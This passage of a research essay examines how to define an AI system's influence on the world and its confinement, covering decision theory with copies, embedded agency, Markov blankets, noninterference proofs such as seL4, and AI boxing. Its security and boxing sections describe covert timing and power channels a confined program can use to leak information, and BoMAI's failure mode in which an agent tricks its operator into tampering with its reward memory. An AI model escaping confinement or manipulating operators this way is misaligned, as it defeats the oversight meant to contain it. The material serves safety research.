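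I think he was right about this claim, with the qualification about coarse-graining. Yudkowsky and wedrifid were right that a safe design can't just assume an answer's effects are unpredictable. The two sides misunderstood each other partly because "butterfly" referred to both the heat from a chip and a sentence that people act on.

### Why ordinary things stay as they are

Even if an electron at the edge of the universe can change the path of every molecule in a room within a fraction of a second, the air pressure remains predictable, because nearly all arrangements of the molecules give the same pressure. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and rearranging the air in the room at random would typically change the number in any particular litre by only a few parts in a trillion. The choice at noon rearranges the molecules thoroughly, but no ordinary pressure gauge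 would detect the difference.

Armstrong uses a similar example of two gases in adjacent compartments of equal size. If someone is about to remove the partition, the average pressure is worth knowing, but the separate pressures don't help predict what comes later. He also observes that which species of plant he has in his garden will affect the positions of atoms in the Sun within about eight minutes. An AI that ignores such details and tracks only averages is already coarse-graining.

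The pressure is nearly the same under either choice, but rearranging the air can move a storm hundreds of kilometres. For the storm, only the odds are the same. A builder can therefore treat a box as isolated either because the outcome barely changes or because its odds stay the same, but only in the first case would nothing noticeable have been different.

### Whose probabilities?

In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), Armstrong accepts that any change spreads through all of the future, but he distinguishes between changes by how well we can predict them. In his example, an AI builds a paperclip inside a box, and an hour later an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. He wants a future in which knowing whether the AI had been switched on would barely change someone's predictions.

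Whether a difference is predictable depends on what the predictor knows. In the XOR model, the engineer may know nothing about one of the bits, so for her the program's choice doesn't change the odds of a hurricane. A machine in the box that knows all the bits could choose sorting in order to cause the hurricane. If we used the engineer's probabilities, this machine would count as having no influence on a storm it deliberately caused. So for an agent that may know more than its builders, the probabilities must reflect at least what the agent knows.

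The engineer's probabilities can also change with hindsight, like those of the spy who finds the key to a one-time pad years later. If somebody recorded all the bits at noon, the engineer could use the records after the hurricane to work out that the program's choice had caused it. For real weather, she would need records of an enormous number of molecules, so she will never be able to do this.

If quantum theory is indeterministic, physical chances avoid some of this relativity, because no amount of information about the present removes them. A storm could then be unpredictable even for the best possible forecaster. In Bohm's deterministic theory, the probabilities reflect only our ignorance. So people who interpret quantum theory differently can disagree about whether the odds were really the same under both choices, even when they expect the same forecasts to succeed.

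### Two numbers instead of one

Park shows that theories of causation disagree about whether the butterfly's flap causes the tornado. On a theory that requires causes to raise the probability of their effects, it does not. A modified version of Lewis's original theory implies that it does, and that almost any other small event at the time does too. Park argues that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle the matter. People developed the concept to help them control things, and in everyday life the kind of dependence they can use also shows up in probabilities. In a chaotic system, one event can depend on another that does not make it more likely.

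Looking at the intermediate steps doesn't help. Park describes a chain of weather conditions from the flap to the tornado, in which each step makes the next more probable. But the further back one traces the chain, the more detailed the description of the conditions has to be, until it is no longer about large-scale weather. The chain exists at that level of detail, but nobody could follow it.

Park seems right about the ordinary word, but a definition for engineers can do better by reporting two numbers. Let $Y_s$ be 1 if some event happens when the program sorts and 0 if it does not, and let $Y_f$ be the same for factoring. With $E$ for the average over everything unknown,

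$$\big|\,E[Y_s] - E[Y_f]\,\big| \;\le\; E\big[\,|Y_s - Y_f|\,\big].$$

The left side is how much the choice shifts the event's probability, and the right side is the probability that the choice changes whether the event happens. Armstrong made the same distinction when he insisted on estimating the probabilities before subtracting. Pearl's framework also includes both quantities. The $do$ operator gives the left side because it averages over the random inputs $U$. Pearl's counterfactuals hold $U$ fixed at its actual value, and averaging the result over the possible values of $U$ gives the right side.

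| Change | Probability that it makes a difference | Shift in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| A different message from a reliable radio transmitter | 1 | 1 |
| One vote among 1,001 coin-toss voters | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| One bit of an XOR that includes a fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| A sneeze in London just before a tornado in Texas | 0 | 0 |

For sealing a box, the shift in probability is the more useful measure, as long as we calculate it using everything the agent inside could know. The shift can be small for a well-insulated box, differs from one action to another, and is large whenever the agent can steer something outside. Every box would eventually fail a test based on the probability of making a difference. That probability is relevant if somebody in the ruined town asks, reasonably, whether the storm would have come anyway.

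## Whether a correlated choice affects what it is correlated with

A second steel box, identical to the first, is in a laboratory several light-years away. Its chip runs the same deterministic program on the same input, so whichever computation the first chip chooses, the second chooses too. Both choices happen before light could travel from one box to the other. Does the choice in the first box affect the choice in the second?

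A correlated choice does not influence what it is correlated with, if influence means response to an intervention. When a technician sets the first chip by tossing a coin, the second behaves as before, and the two match only half the time. The quantum test leads to the same conclusion, because nothing anyone does to the first box in that time changes the reduced state of the second. But the coin toss replaces the program's own choice, and the question was about that choice. An agent that knows it has a copy still has to decide whether to count the copy's behaviour as a result of its own choice.

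### A dilemma with a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) has a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each cares only about its own money, and the agent's payoffs are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

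Someone who follows causal decision theory holds the copy's choice fixed, because her own choice does not cause it. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ dollars and defecting is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$ dollars, so defecting is better by 1,000 dollars whatever $p$ is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1,000 dollars.

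*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Suppose the copy is slightly imperfect, so that the two choices match with probability $q$. The values in dollars are then

$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q,$$

$$V(\text{defect}) = 1{,}000\,q + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.99$, cooperating has an expected value of $990,000 and defecting $11,000. Cooperating is better whenever $q$ is above 0.5005, so even a very weak correlation is enough.

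*Functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and recommends the output that would have the best results. The copy computes the same function as the agent, so their choices change together. The expected values of cooperating and defecting are again $990,000 and $11,000, so the agent cooperates.

A predictor can take the copy's place. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes. Evidential and functional decision theorists usually take only the opaque box, because they calculate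 an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking it alone and $11,000 for taking both.

The engineer can also be a predictor. Suppose that in the morning she runs the program on her laptop, sees it choose sorting, and emails the result to her colleague. Only a very good argument could show that the program's choice at noon affected that email, and functional decision theory is an attempt to provide one.

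### Good news and termites

Evidential decision theorists need not claim that the agent affects its copy. They can say that influence is irrelevant to the choice, and that causal decision theorists include outcomes in their calculations that they know will not happen. If an agent thinks her perfect copy has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating, the expected value of her own cooperation is $10,000 under causal decision theory, although she is certain that she will get $1 million if she cooperates.

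But evidence is too broad a definition of influence. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000, but only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will refuse.

Once the letter arrives, paying is proof that the house is free of termites. By evidential reasoning, she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. People who pay when they get such letters have termites as often as people who refuse, and they lose an extra $1,000 whenever a letter comes. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay.

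### Two calculators

Functional decision theorists have to explain why the copy depends on the agent's choice when the termites do not. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly will too, because both displays depend on the same calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. It does not require a shared history, since a calculator built by aliens would also display 7336. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, that match is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

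A small model shows how this differs from causal decision theory. Let $F$ be the output of the function, $X$ the agent's choice and $X'$ the copy's choice, with 1 for cooperating:

$$X = F, \qquad X' = F \oplus U.$$

The random input $U$ is 1 with probability 0.01, in which case the copy makes a mistake. If both outputs of $F$ seem equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(X'=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.5,$$

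$$P(X'=1 \mid do(F=1)) = 0.99.$$

A causal decision theorist intervenes on the agent's choice, $X$, while a functional decision theorist intervenes on the function, $F$. Even in the second model, no arrow runs from $X$ to the copy's choice, $X'$. The copy's choice depends on $F$, which is not inside either box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no physical signal passes between the boxes, and they take no position on what kind of thing a function is.

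Causal decision theorists argue that the agent cannot affect the copy's choice, and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument changes the agent's output while holding the copy's fixed, which is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

Causal decision theory also seems to go badly wrong in the following case. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death predicts perfectly which city the man will be in, and the man can flee to Aleppo for $1,000. A causal decision theorist in his position treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he acts as if he had at least an even chance of surviving. He is then offered, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. He values survival at $1,000,000, and the coin would give him a real 50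 per cent chance of it, but he turns it down because he thinks he already has at least that chance.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the causal answer in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If the opaque box is empty, someone who takes only that box gets nothing. He also doubts that functional decision theorists do better overall, since that depends on their surroundings, where somebody might, for example, set out to punish them.

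Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist who cares about her copy will cooperate anyway. With the payoffs above, cooperating raises the pair's total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the copy cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if it defects. So cooperation does not require influence over the copy's choice. But this solution changes what the agent wants, and leaves open what a selfish agent should do.

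*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see that the left one contains a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right one is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb on the left because the simulation chose right. According to functional decision theory, she should still take the left box, because if her decision function selected left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too and there would be no bomb.

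A defender can reply that agents who would choose left almost never face a bomb and save $100 each time. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, describes the two sides as stuck at this point. The reply may be a good reason to build agents that choose left. But if this agent takes the left box, she will burn. Functional decision theorists compare how things go for agents with different functions, which is different from what her taking this box would do.

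### If a sum had a different answer

A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input. Asking what would have happened if it had given a different output is therefore like asking what would have happened if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such a question a *logical counterfactual* or *counterlogical*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the main drawback of their proposal is the lack of a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals. Their formula requires a graph of what depends on which mathematical facts, and they do not know how to infer that graph from observation.

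Schwarz points out that mathematicians doing a proof by contradiction accept whatever follows from the false assumption, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the program in fact chooses one box, supposing that it chose two leads to a contradiction, so it would follow that the opaque box is both empty and full. MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which the sum has a different answer, and finds that its laws of nature would be so different that it might contain no atoms.

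Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. This reply helps an agent that has not yet worked out its own decision. It helps less after the choice, when we know what the program does on that input and want to know whether its choice affected anything.

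Demski and Garrabrant show in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the trouble can also arise before the choice. An agent can take $5 or $10, and wants as much money as possible. Its program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0".

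1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true. So is the second half, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if one can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, then one can prove $P$ itself. In symbols, with $\Box$ for "it is provable that", $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$.

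So a proof exists, and the agent takes the $5 and never tests its belief about the $10. Conditional probability does not help an agent that already knows what it will do, since the probability of an outcome given an action with probability zero is $0/0$.

Schwarz suggests supposing that the agent is the kind that chooses differently, which is not impossible. For the two boxes, we can suppose that someone had loaded both with a program that factors. Both chips would then factor, without contradiction. But the influence would then come from whoever loaded the program, not from the chip at noon. And if two civilisations wrote the same program independently, changing one would not change the other.

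It can also be unclear whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The calculator computes a different function if the sign means the same there as here, but the same function in a different notation if the sign means the opposite. MacAskill thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary. We can interpret exact copies in the same way, but the engineer's laptop may represent the program quite differently from the chip in the box.

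A predictor may not compute the agent's function at all. In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor relies on nationality. Her prediction beats chance, but it seems to depend on the agent's decision no more than the storm depends on the barometer. On the other hand, *notes on can you control the past* observes that cooperation between copies requires only that they share the procedure they use for this decision, not a whole mind.

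### Why an entangled particle is different

Suppose each box also holds one particle of an entangled singlet pair. If the agent in the first box measures its particle and finds 0, it knows that the same measurement in the other box gives 1. As with the copy, it learns something about a distant event without receiving a signal.

With the copy, what matches is the agent's choice:

$$P(\text{copy sorts} \mid \text{agent chooses sorting}) = 1,$$

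$$P(\text{copy sorts} \mid \text{agent chooses factoring}) = 0.$$

With the particle, the agent chooses only which property to measure. Whatever it chooses,

$$P(\text{distant result is } 1 \mid \text{choice of measurement}) = \tfrac12.$$

The agent's result matches the distant one, but the agent cannot choose its result, so the prospect of earning a million dollars for a distant result of 1 gives it no way to produce one. If the agent would instead earn the million if its copy sorts, the same information leads both programs to the same decision, whatever reasons the agent acts on.

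Entanglement can allow perfect copies to behave differently. Suppose both copies follow the rule "cooperate on 0, defect on 1" and measure the same property of their entangled particles, which give opposite results. One will cooperate and the other will defect, which is impossible for two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs. But neither copy can choose which of them defects.

Philosophers disagree about whether entanglement creates a problem like Newcomb's. In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton argue that on three of eight hypotheses about entangled pairs, there are bets on which causal decision theory conflicts with both evidential decision theory and the observed statistics. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that these experiments are not Newcomb problems,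 and that a causal decision theorist should take every lawlike correlation into account, including one without a cause. Schwarz objects that a version of Ahmed's argument assumes the kind of predetermined chances that Bell's theorem ruled out. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper seem right about ordinary bets on results, since entanglement carries no signal.

### Where the agent ends

If the agent is the chip in the first box, its copy is outside that box and the agent's choice does not affect it. If the agent is the computation, it is in both boxes, so the copy's choice is the agent's own act and not an effect on something outside. Nothing passes through the steel in either case. The predictor's money does change the world outside, but that change starts from her model of the agent, which is not sealed in.

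Demski and Garrabrant similarly say that when two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether one controls both depends on where we draw the boundary around "yourself". They compare Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Alexei is separate from the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy is made of the same material as the rest of her world, and her choices are facts about it.

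AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is like Alexei in that it exchanges actions and observations with its environment through fixed channels. An embedded agent like Emmy has no such channels, and a large enough environment may contain copies of her. Demski and Garrabrant show that the standard theories presuppose a boundary between agent and environment, but they do not supply one for embedded agents. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since tried to prove the common criticisms of AIXI, using a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

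#### A table of options

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a boundary and study what follows from it. A *Cartesian frame* consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the world resulting from each combination:

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

One can write a frame as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment. The agent can *ensure* an outcome if some row contains that outcome in every column. For the steel box, the worlds might be a temperature in the room and a fine pattern in the motion of the air:

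| | Cool room | Warm room |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | 20 °C, pattern 1 | 25 °C, pattern 2 |
| Factor | 20 °C, pattern 3 | 25 °C, pattern 4 |

The program can ensure that the pattern is 1 or 2 by sorting, but it cannot ensure any particular temperature. Garrabrant and colleagues also define how to move to a coarser description of the worlds. If we keep only the temperatures, the two rows become identical, so they count as the same act in the framework. This suggests defining a box as sealed, relative to a description of the outside, if all its rows are the same under that description.

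The payoff table for the copies is also a frame with two rows and two columns. In it, the agent can ensure at least $1,000 by defecting, but no row guarantees a million. If we instead treat the two perfect copies as a single agent, the frame has only one column:

| | The only case |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 each |
| Both defect | $1,000 each |

This agent can ensure a million. The causal decision theorist reasons with the larger table and the functional decision theorist with the smaller one. Both tables are legitimate Cartesian frames, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them.

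#### Markov blankets

A *Markov blanket* is an attempt to find the boundary in the statistics. Pearl introduced the idea in 1988, for working out which variables in a model are relevant to each other. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) defines a blanket $b$ around internal variables $\mu$ as a set that makes them independent of the external variables $\eta$:

$$P(\mu, \eta \mid b) = P(\mu \mid b)\,P(\eta \mid b).$$

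In a causal graph, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others divide the blanket of an organism into *sensory states*, which affect the inside but are not affected by it, and *active states*, which affect the outside but are not affected by it.

If the chip warms the steel and the steel warms the room, the steel separates the two in the sense that someone who knows the exact state of the steel throughout learns nothing more about the room from the chip. The chip still influences the room through the steel, so a Markov blanket is not a seal. A blanket can also include things that aren't part of a physical surface. The program loaded that morning directly causes what the chip does, so it belongs to the chip's blanket, and it separates the chip from its distant copy.

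*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes blankets as a precise criterion for where a mind ends, and concludes that minds have nested boundaries that sometimes include objects in the environment. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues think claims of this kind confuse two ideas. *The empire strikes back* (2021) summarises their criticism as saying that "Pearl blankets" describe independence between variables in a model, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to mark the edges of real things, and that the success of the first does not justify belief in the second. The paper replies that both are the same concept, applied to static inference in one case and to changing systems in the other, and that blankets can be treated simply as useful instruments.

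That reply makes the blanket much less useful for deciding where the agent ends. If a blanket is an instrument, it depends on the variables chosen for the model, and a different model may have a different blanket. Given a set of variables and their probabilities, the method finds boundaries around bricks and storms as well as agents. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) makes the more modest claim that an organism produces its boundary by maintaining itself, and that the blanket is a statistical description of the result.

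#### Boundaries that leak

Andrew Critch, a researcher in AI safety, wants a definition that covers the boundaries of living things. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he defines a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket that persists through time. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a later essay by another writer, explains that Critch measures infiltration using mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. To measure leaks in the other direction, let $V$ be the inside, $B$ the boundary and $E$ the outside. The leak in one step of time is roughly

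$$I(E_{t+1};\, V_t \mid E_t, B_t),$$

or how much the inside now reveals about the outside a moment later, to someone who already knows the present state of the outside and the boundary.

Under this measure, the first box does not leak into its copy. The copy is part of $E$, and its present state already fixes what it will do next, so the first chip's state adds no information about it. But the measure depends on the probabilities in the model. If the model treats it as certain that the program will sort, the chip's choice carries no information, and the measured leak is zero even for a cardboard box with a radio transmitter inside. The measure can detect the transmitter only if the model includes more than one choice the program might make.

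Critch's definition can therefore be used to test and rank proposed boundaries, but only after someone has chosen the variables and the probabilities. The later essay suggests that an AI system might infer such boundaries by itself from the causal structure of the world. Whether this would work outside simple models is an open question.

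## Using influence to define confinement of an AI system

Computer security researchers choose a boundary at the start rather than trying to infer one. They list the commands each user can give and the outputs each user can see, and define "no effect outside" only in terms of that list, without settling what influence is in physics.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to confine a running program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. A company might want this if it runs its accounts through a tax program whose author it does not trust.

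Lampson described three kinds of channel. The program can write to storage that other programs read. It can encode some of the customer's data in a channel it legitimately needs, such as the amount it bills for its services. It can also use a *covert channel*, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program that computes heavily for one second and idles for the next changes the load on the computer. Another program can measure the changes in its own speed and decode the slowdown as a 1 and the speedup as a 0. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, also list power consumption, which is close to how the steel box leaks.

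Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. This is a problem for any definition of confinement that relies on a list of channels, because a program can escape confinement through a single channel missing from the list.

### Deleting a user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a definition called *noninterference*, which looks at results instead of channels. They treat the computer as a machine with a state. Each command changes the state by a fixed rule, and another rule gives what each user sees. A group of users $G$ does not interfere with a user $u$ if deleting all of the group's commands from the record would leave what $u$ sees unchanged:

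$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u\big(P_G(w)\big) \quad \text{for every record } w.$$

Here $P_G(w)$ is the record without the group's commands, and $\text{out}_u$ is what $u$ sees after the machine has carried out a record.

Suppose that the agent in the box and the engineer outside share a machine with ten blocks of storage, and that each file takes up one block. The log has four steps:

1. The agent writes 7 to its file.
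2. The engineer writes 3 to her file.
3. The agent writes 5 to its file.
4. The engineer opens her file.

Deleting the agent's commands leaves only steps 2 and 4. Whether this changes what the engineer sees depends on how the machine works:

| Machine | What she sees after the full log | What she sees after the shortened log |
|---|---|---|
| Separate files | 3 | 3 |
| One file that both users share | 5 | 3 |
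| Separate files, but her screen also shows the free space | 3, with 8 blocks free | 3, with 9 blocks free |

The second and third machines fail. In the third, the agent cannot touch the engineer's file, but it can signal to her by creating or deleting its own.

The first machine passes for this log, but it has to pass for every possible log, and there are infinitely many. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents a theorem, based on later work by Goguen and Meseguer, that reduces the task to checking single steps. Call two states "alike" if the engineer's file is the same in both. The machine is secure if it meets three conditions:

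1. In states that are alike, the engineer's commands give her the same outputs.
2. If someone gives the same command in two states that are alike, the resulting states are alike.
3. A command from the agent always leads to a state that is like the one before it.

These conditions are enough because they keep the two states alike when the full log and the shortened log are run from the same starting state. A command from the agent changes the state only in the full run, and by condition 3 the two states stay alike. A command from the engineer runs in both, and they stay alike by condition 2. Condition 1 then guarantees that the engineer sees the same thing at the end of both runs.

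Noninterference uses a history without the agent's commands as its baseline, but for a machine that passes, the choice of baseline doesn't matter. Two logs that differ only in the agent's commands become identical when those commands are removed, so they must look the same to the engineer. For example, if she can't tell sorting from doing nothing, or factoring from doing nothing, then she can't tell sorting from factoring.

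The definition also handles the engineer's email correctly. If she sent it with one of her own commands that morning, that command stays in the record when we delete the agent's commands, just as it remained after Pearl's surgery.

### Where the agent appears in the record

Deleting commands has no effect on anything already in the machine. *A Classical Automata Approach to Noninterference Type Problems* (Moskowitz and Costich, 1992) therefore requires a secure starting state, one without, for example, a hidden instruction to change the low-security user's data after that user's next three inputs.

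An AI system can cause the same problem, because someone usually loads its program before the log begins. McLean points out in *Security Models and Information Flow* that noninterference treats programs as part of the machine and protects only users' input. In his example, a machine turns public numbers into secret cryptographic keys. It could display every key on a public screen without violating noninterference, since there is no secret input to delete.

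If we treat the program in the steel box as part of the machine, it gives no commands, so it passes the test even if it broadcasts its answer by radio. McLean fixes this by counting programs as inputs. We can then compare what happens outside with and without the program, or treat the program as a user and record all its actions in the log.

### What someone outside can deduce

In 1986, David Sutherland proposed a different definition, *nondeducibility*, which asks only what an observer can infer. Let $H$ be what happens on the secret side and $L$ what the observer sees. As McLean restates it, no information flows if nothing the observer sees ever rules out a possible $H$:

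$$p(H) > 0 \ \text{and}\ p(L) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p(H \mid L) > 0.$$

Swapping $H$ and $L$ leaves this condition unchanged, so it doesn't distinguish which way information flows. In an example from McLean, a low-security user picks a number, and the machine shows it to a high-security user, who must enter a different one. The low-security user can deduce that the other user's number differs from hers, which is a flow of information under nondeducibility, even though the only influence runs from her choice to the other user's.

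The definition also leaves out probability. Suppose the agent stores a random four-digit number. When the engineer presses a key, the machine tosses a fair coin and shows her either the agent's number or another random one. If she sees 4921, the probability that the agent's number is 4921 rises from 0.0001 to about 0.5. Every other number is still possible, though, so the machine counts as secure under nondeducibility. McLean uses a similar machine to argue against an extension of noninterference to systems that behave randomly.

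Nondeducibility is also too weak when the sender knows the noise, because an agent that can read the key of a one-time pad before choosing its message can produce any output it wants. A later approach defines security in terms of users' strategies, so it can cover an agent that chooses its commands based on what it has seen. Clark and Hunt's *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* traces this approach to work by Wittbold and Johnson in 1990.

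Adding probabilities does not remove the need for causes. McLean considers a rule that is very close to requiring Critch's measure of leaks to be zero. What the low-security side looks like now must not depend on the previous state of the secret side, once we know the previous state of the low-security side:

$$p(L_t \mid H_{t-1}, L_{t-1}) = p(L_t \mid L_{t-1}).$$

He then describes a computer that writes each new piece of a low-security user's data to a secret audit file before writing it to the user's own file. The audit file predicts what the user's file will contain a moment later, so this counts as a leak under the rule. But both files get their contents from the user, so they are correlated through a common cause, like the barometer and the storm. McLean concludes that a breach of security requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one. Using the full history of both sides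 might solve this case, but he doesn't claim that it solves all of them.

Noninterference is a better starting point than nondeducibility for defining confinement because it compares what happens under different commands. Nondeducibility can give the wrong direction of influence and miss a strong clue.

### What the model leaves out

A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs in the model. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users can presumably get information in other ways, but do not attempt to describe them. Moskowitz and Costich similarly leave out the time between one state and the next.

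Suppose the engineer's file takes one second to open when the agent is idle and two seconds when it is busy. If the log contains only commands and the numbers on her screen, the machine with separate files still passes. If we add a clock to her screen, the machine fails, although the physical machine has not changed.

Some researchers include time in the model. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) studies systems in which every agent knows the time on a global clock, which lets the definitions capture some timing attacks. It shows that a computer can always determine whether a finite system satisfies certain versions of nondeducibility, including one that covers strategies. But a clock that counts the machine's steps doesn't measure how long each step takes, and even a perfect clock wouldn't measure the heat of the steel.

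#### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a *kernel*, the central part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do. *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* presents a proof about the 8,830 lines of C code that implement it. Earlier proofs of this kind had used simplified models that people wrote by hand. The property is a version of noninterference that lets information flow only along permitted routes. It covers storage and the order of events, but not the fine timing of the hardware. NICTA (2013), the research organisation behind the proof, stated in its slides that the result applied to computers with a single processor core.

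The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. The developers have since removed the compiler from this list by checking its output automatically, on the types of processor that support this and with the right settings. seL4's website now lists five assumptions:

- The parts of the kernel in hand-written assembly code are correct.
- The boot code, which sets up the starting state, is correct.
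- The kernel correctly manages the machine, including its memory caches.
- The hardware works as it should.
- Devices that can access memory without going through the processor do not interfere.

Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, says some of these low-level parts may still contain faults, though people have reviewed them thoroughly by hand.

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says the developers know this is false. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model, which include all storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels. The developers add that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

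Even so, seL4 is much better than an unproved system, because its developers have said which parts still need checking by other means.

### Boxing an AI system

Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes boxed systems as having "extremely restricted manipulable channels of causal interaction with the outside universe". The word "manipulable" excludes effects that the agent cannot steer, such as the effect of a chip's heat on the weather.

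Arbital's definition lets influence out through a few channels, so plain noninterference is too strict for it. Rushby deals with a similar case in computer security, a device that encrypts messages as they pass from one side to the other. The contents must go through the encryption unit, but the network has to read the addresses, so those go through a bypass. The incoming side necessarily influences the outgoing side, but it must do so only through the encryption unit and the bypass.

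In Rushby's framework, a command on the incoming side may affect the outgoing side only if one of the two components acts in between. We keep the commands that are followed by such an action, delete all the others from that side of the record, and compare the outputs as before. For the steel box, the permitted component could be a single line of text on a screen. The box would be confined if the agent affected things in the model of the outside only through that line. Rushby notes that specifying what the permitted components must do is a separate problem. For AI boxing, that is harder than showing that the agent has no other influence on the outside.

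### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a sealed room with a limit on the agent's objective. The agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. In each episode, BoMAI tries to maximise only that episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

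The safety argument assumes that while the door is closed, the agent cannot affect the outside world in a way that changes its reward. The agent's actions can affect the operator, who can then leave and change the outside world, and those changes can affect what happens in the room in later episodes. But by then the rewards for the current episode are fixed, so seizing power outside would not help the agent achieve its goal.

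This assumption is weaker than perfect sealing. Cohen and colleagues propose a room that blocks every known way for information to travel through space, but their argument would still hold if a little heat escaped through the wall. It would fail if the agent could use that heat to make someone outside send a signal back into the room before the episode ended.

The agent also has to learn from experience that outside effects are useless to it. Cohen and colleagues describe how it could fail to learn this. The agent might think its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up containing, instead of the number the operator gave it. It might then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience is consistent with both theories of its reward.

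Their remedy is to make the agent prefer models that use little memory during an episode. A model with room for $\ell$ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 0.5$ and everything else is equal, 100 extra cells multiply a model's starting weight by about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more cells, so the agent should come to prefer models in which the outside world doesn't change until the door opens.

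Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if, in the model, current rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the current episode affect. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. Given this assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. In support, they report that memory use increased with environment size among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard.

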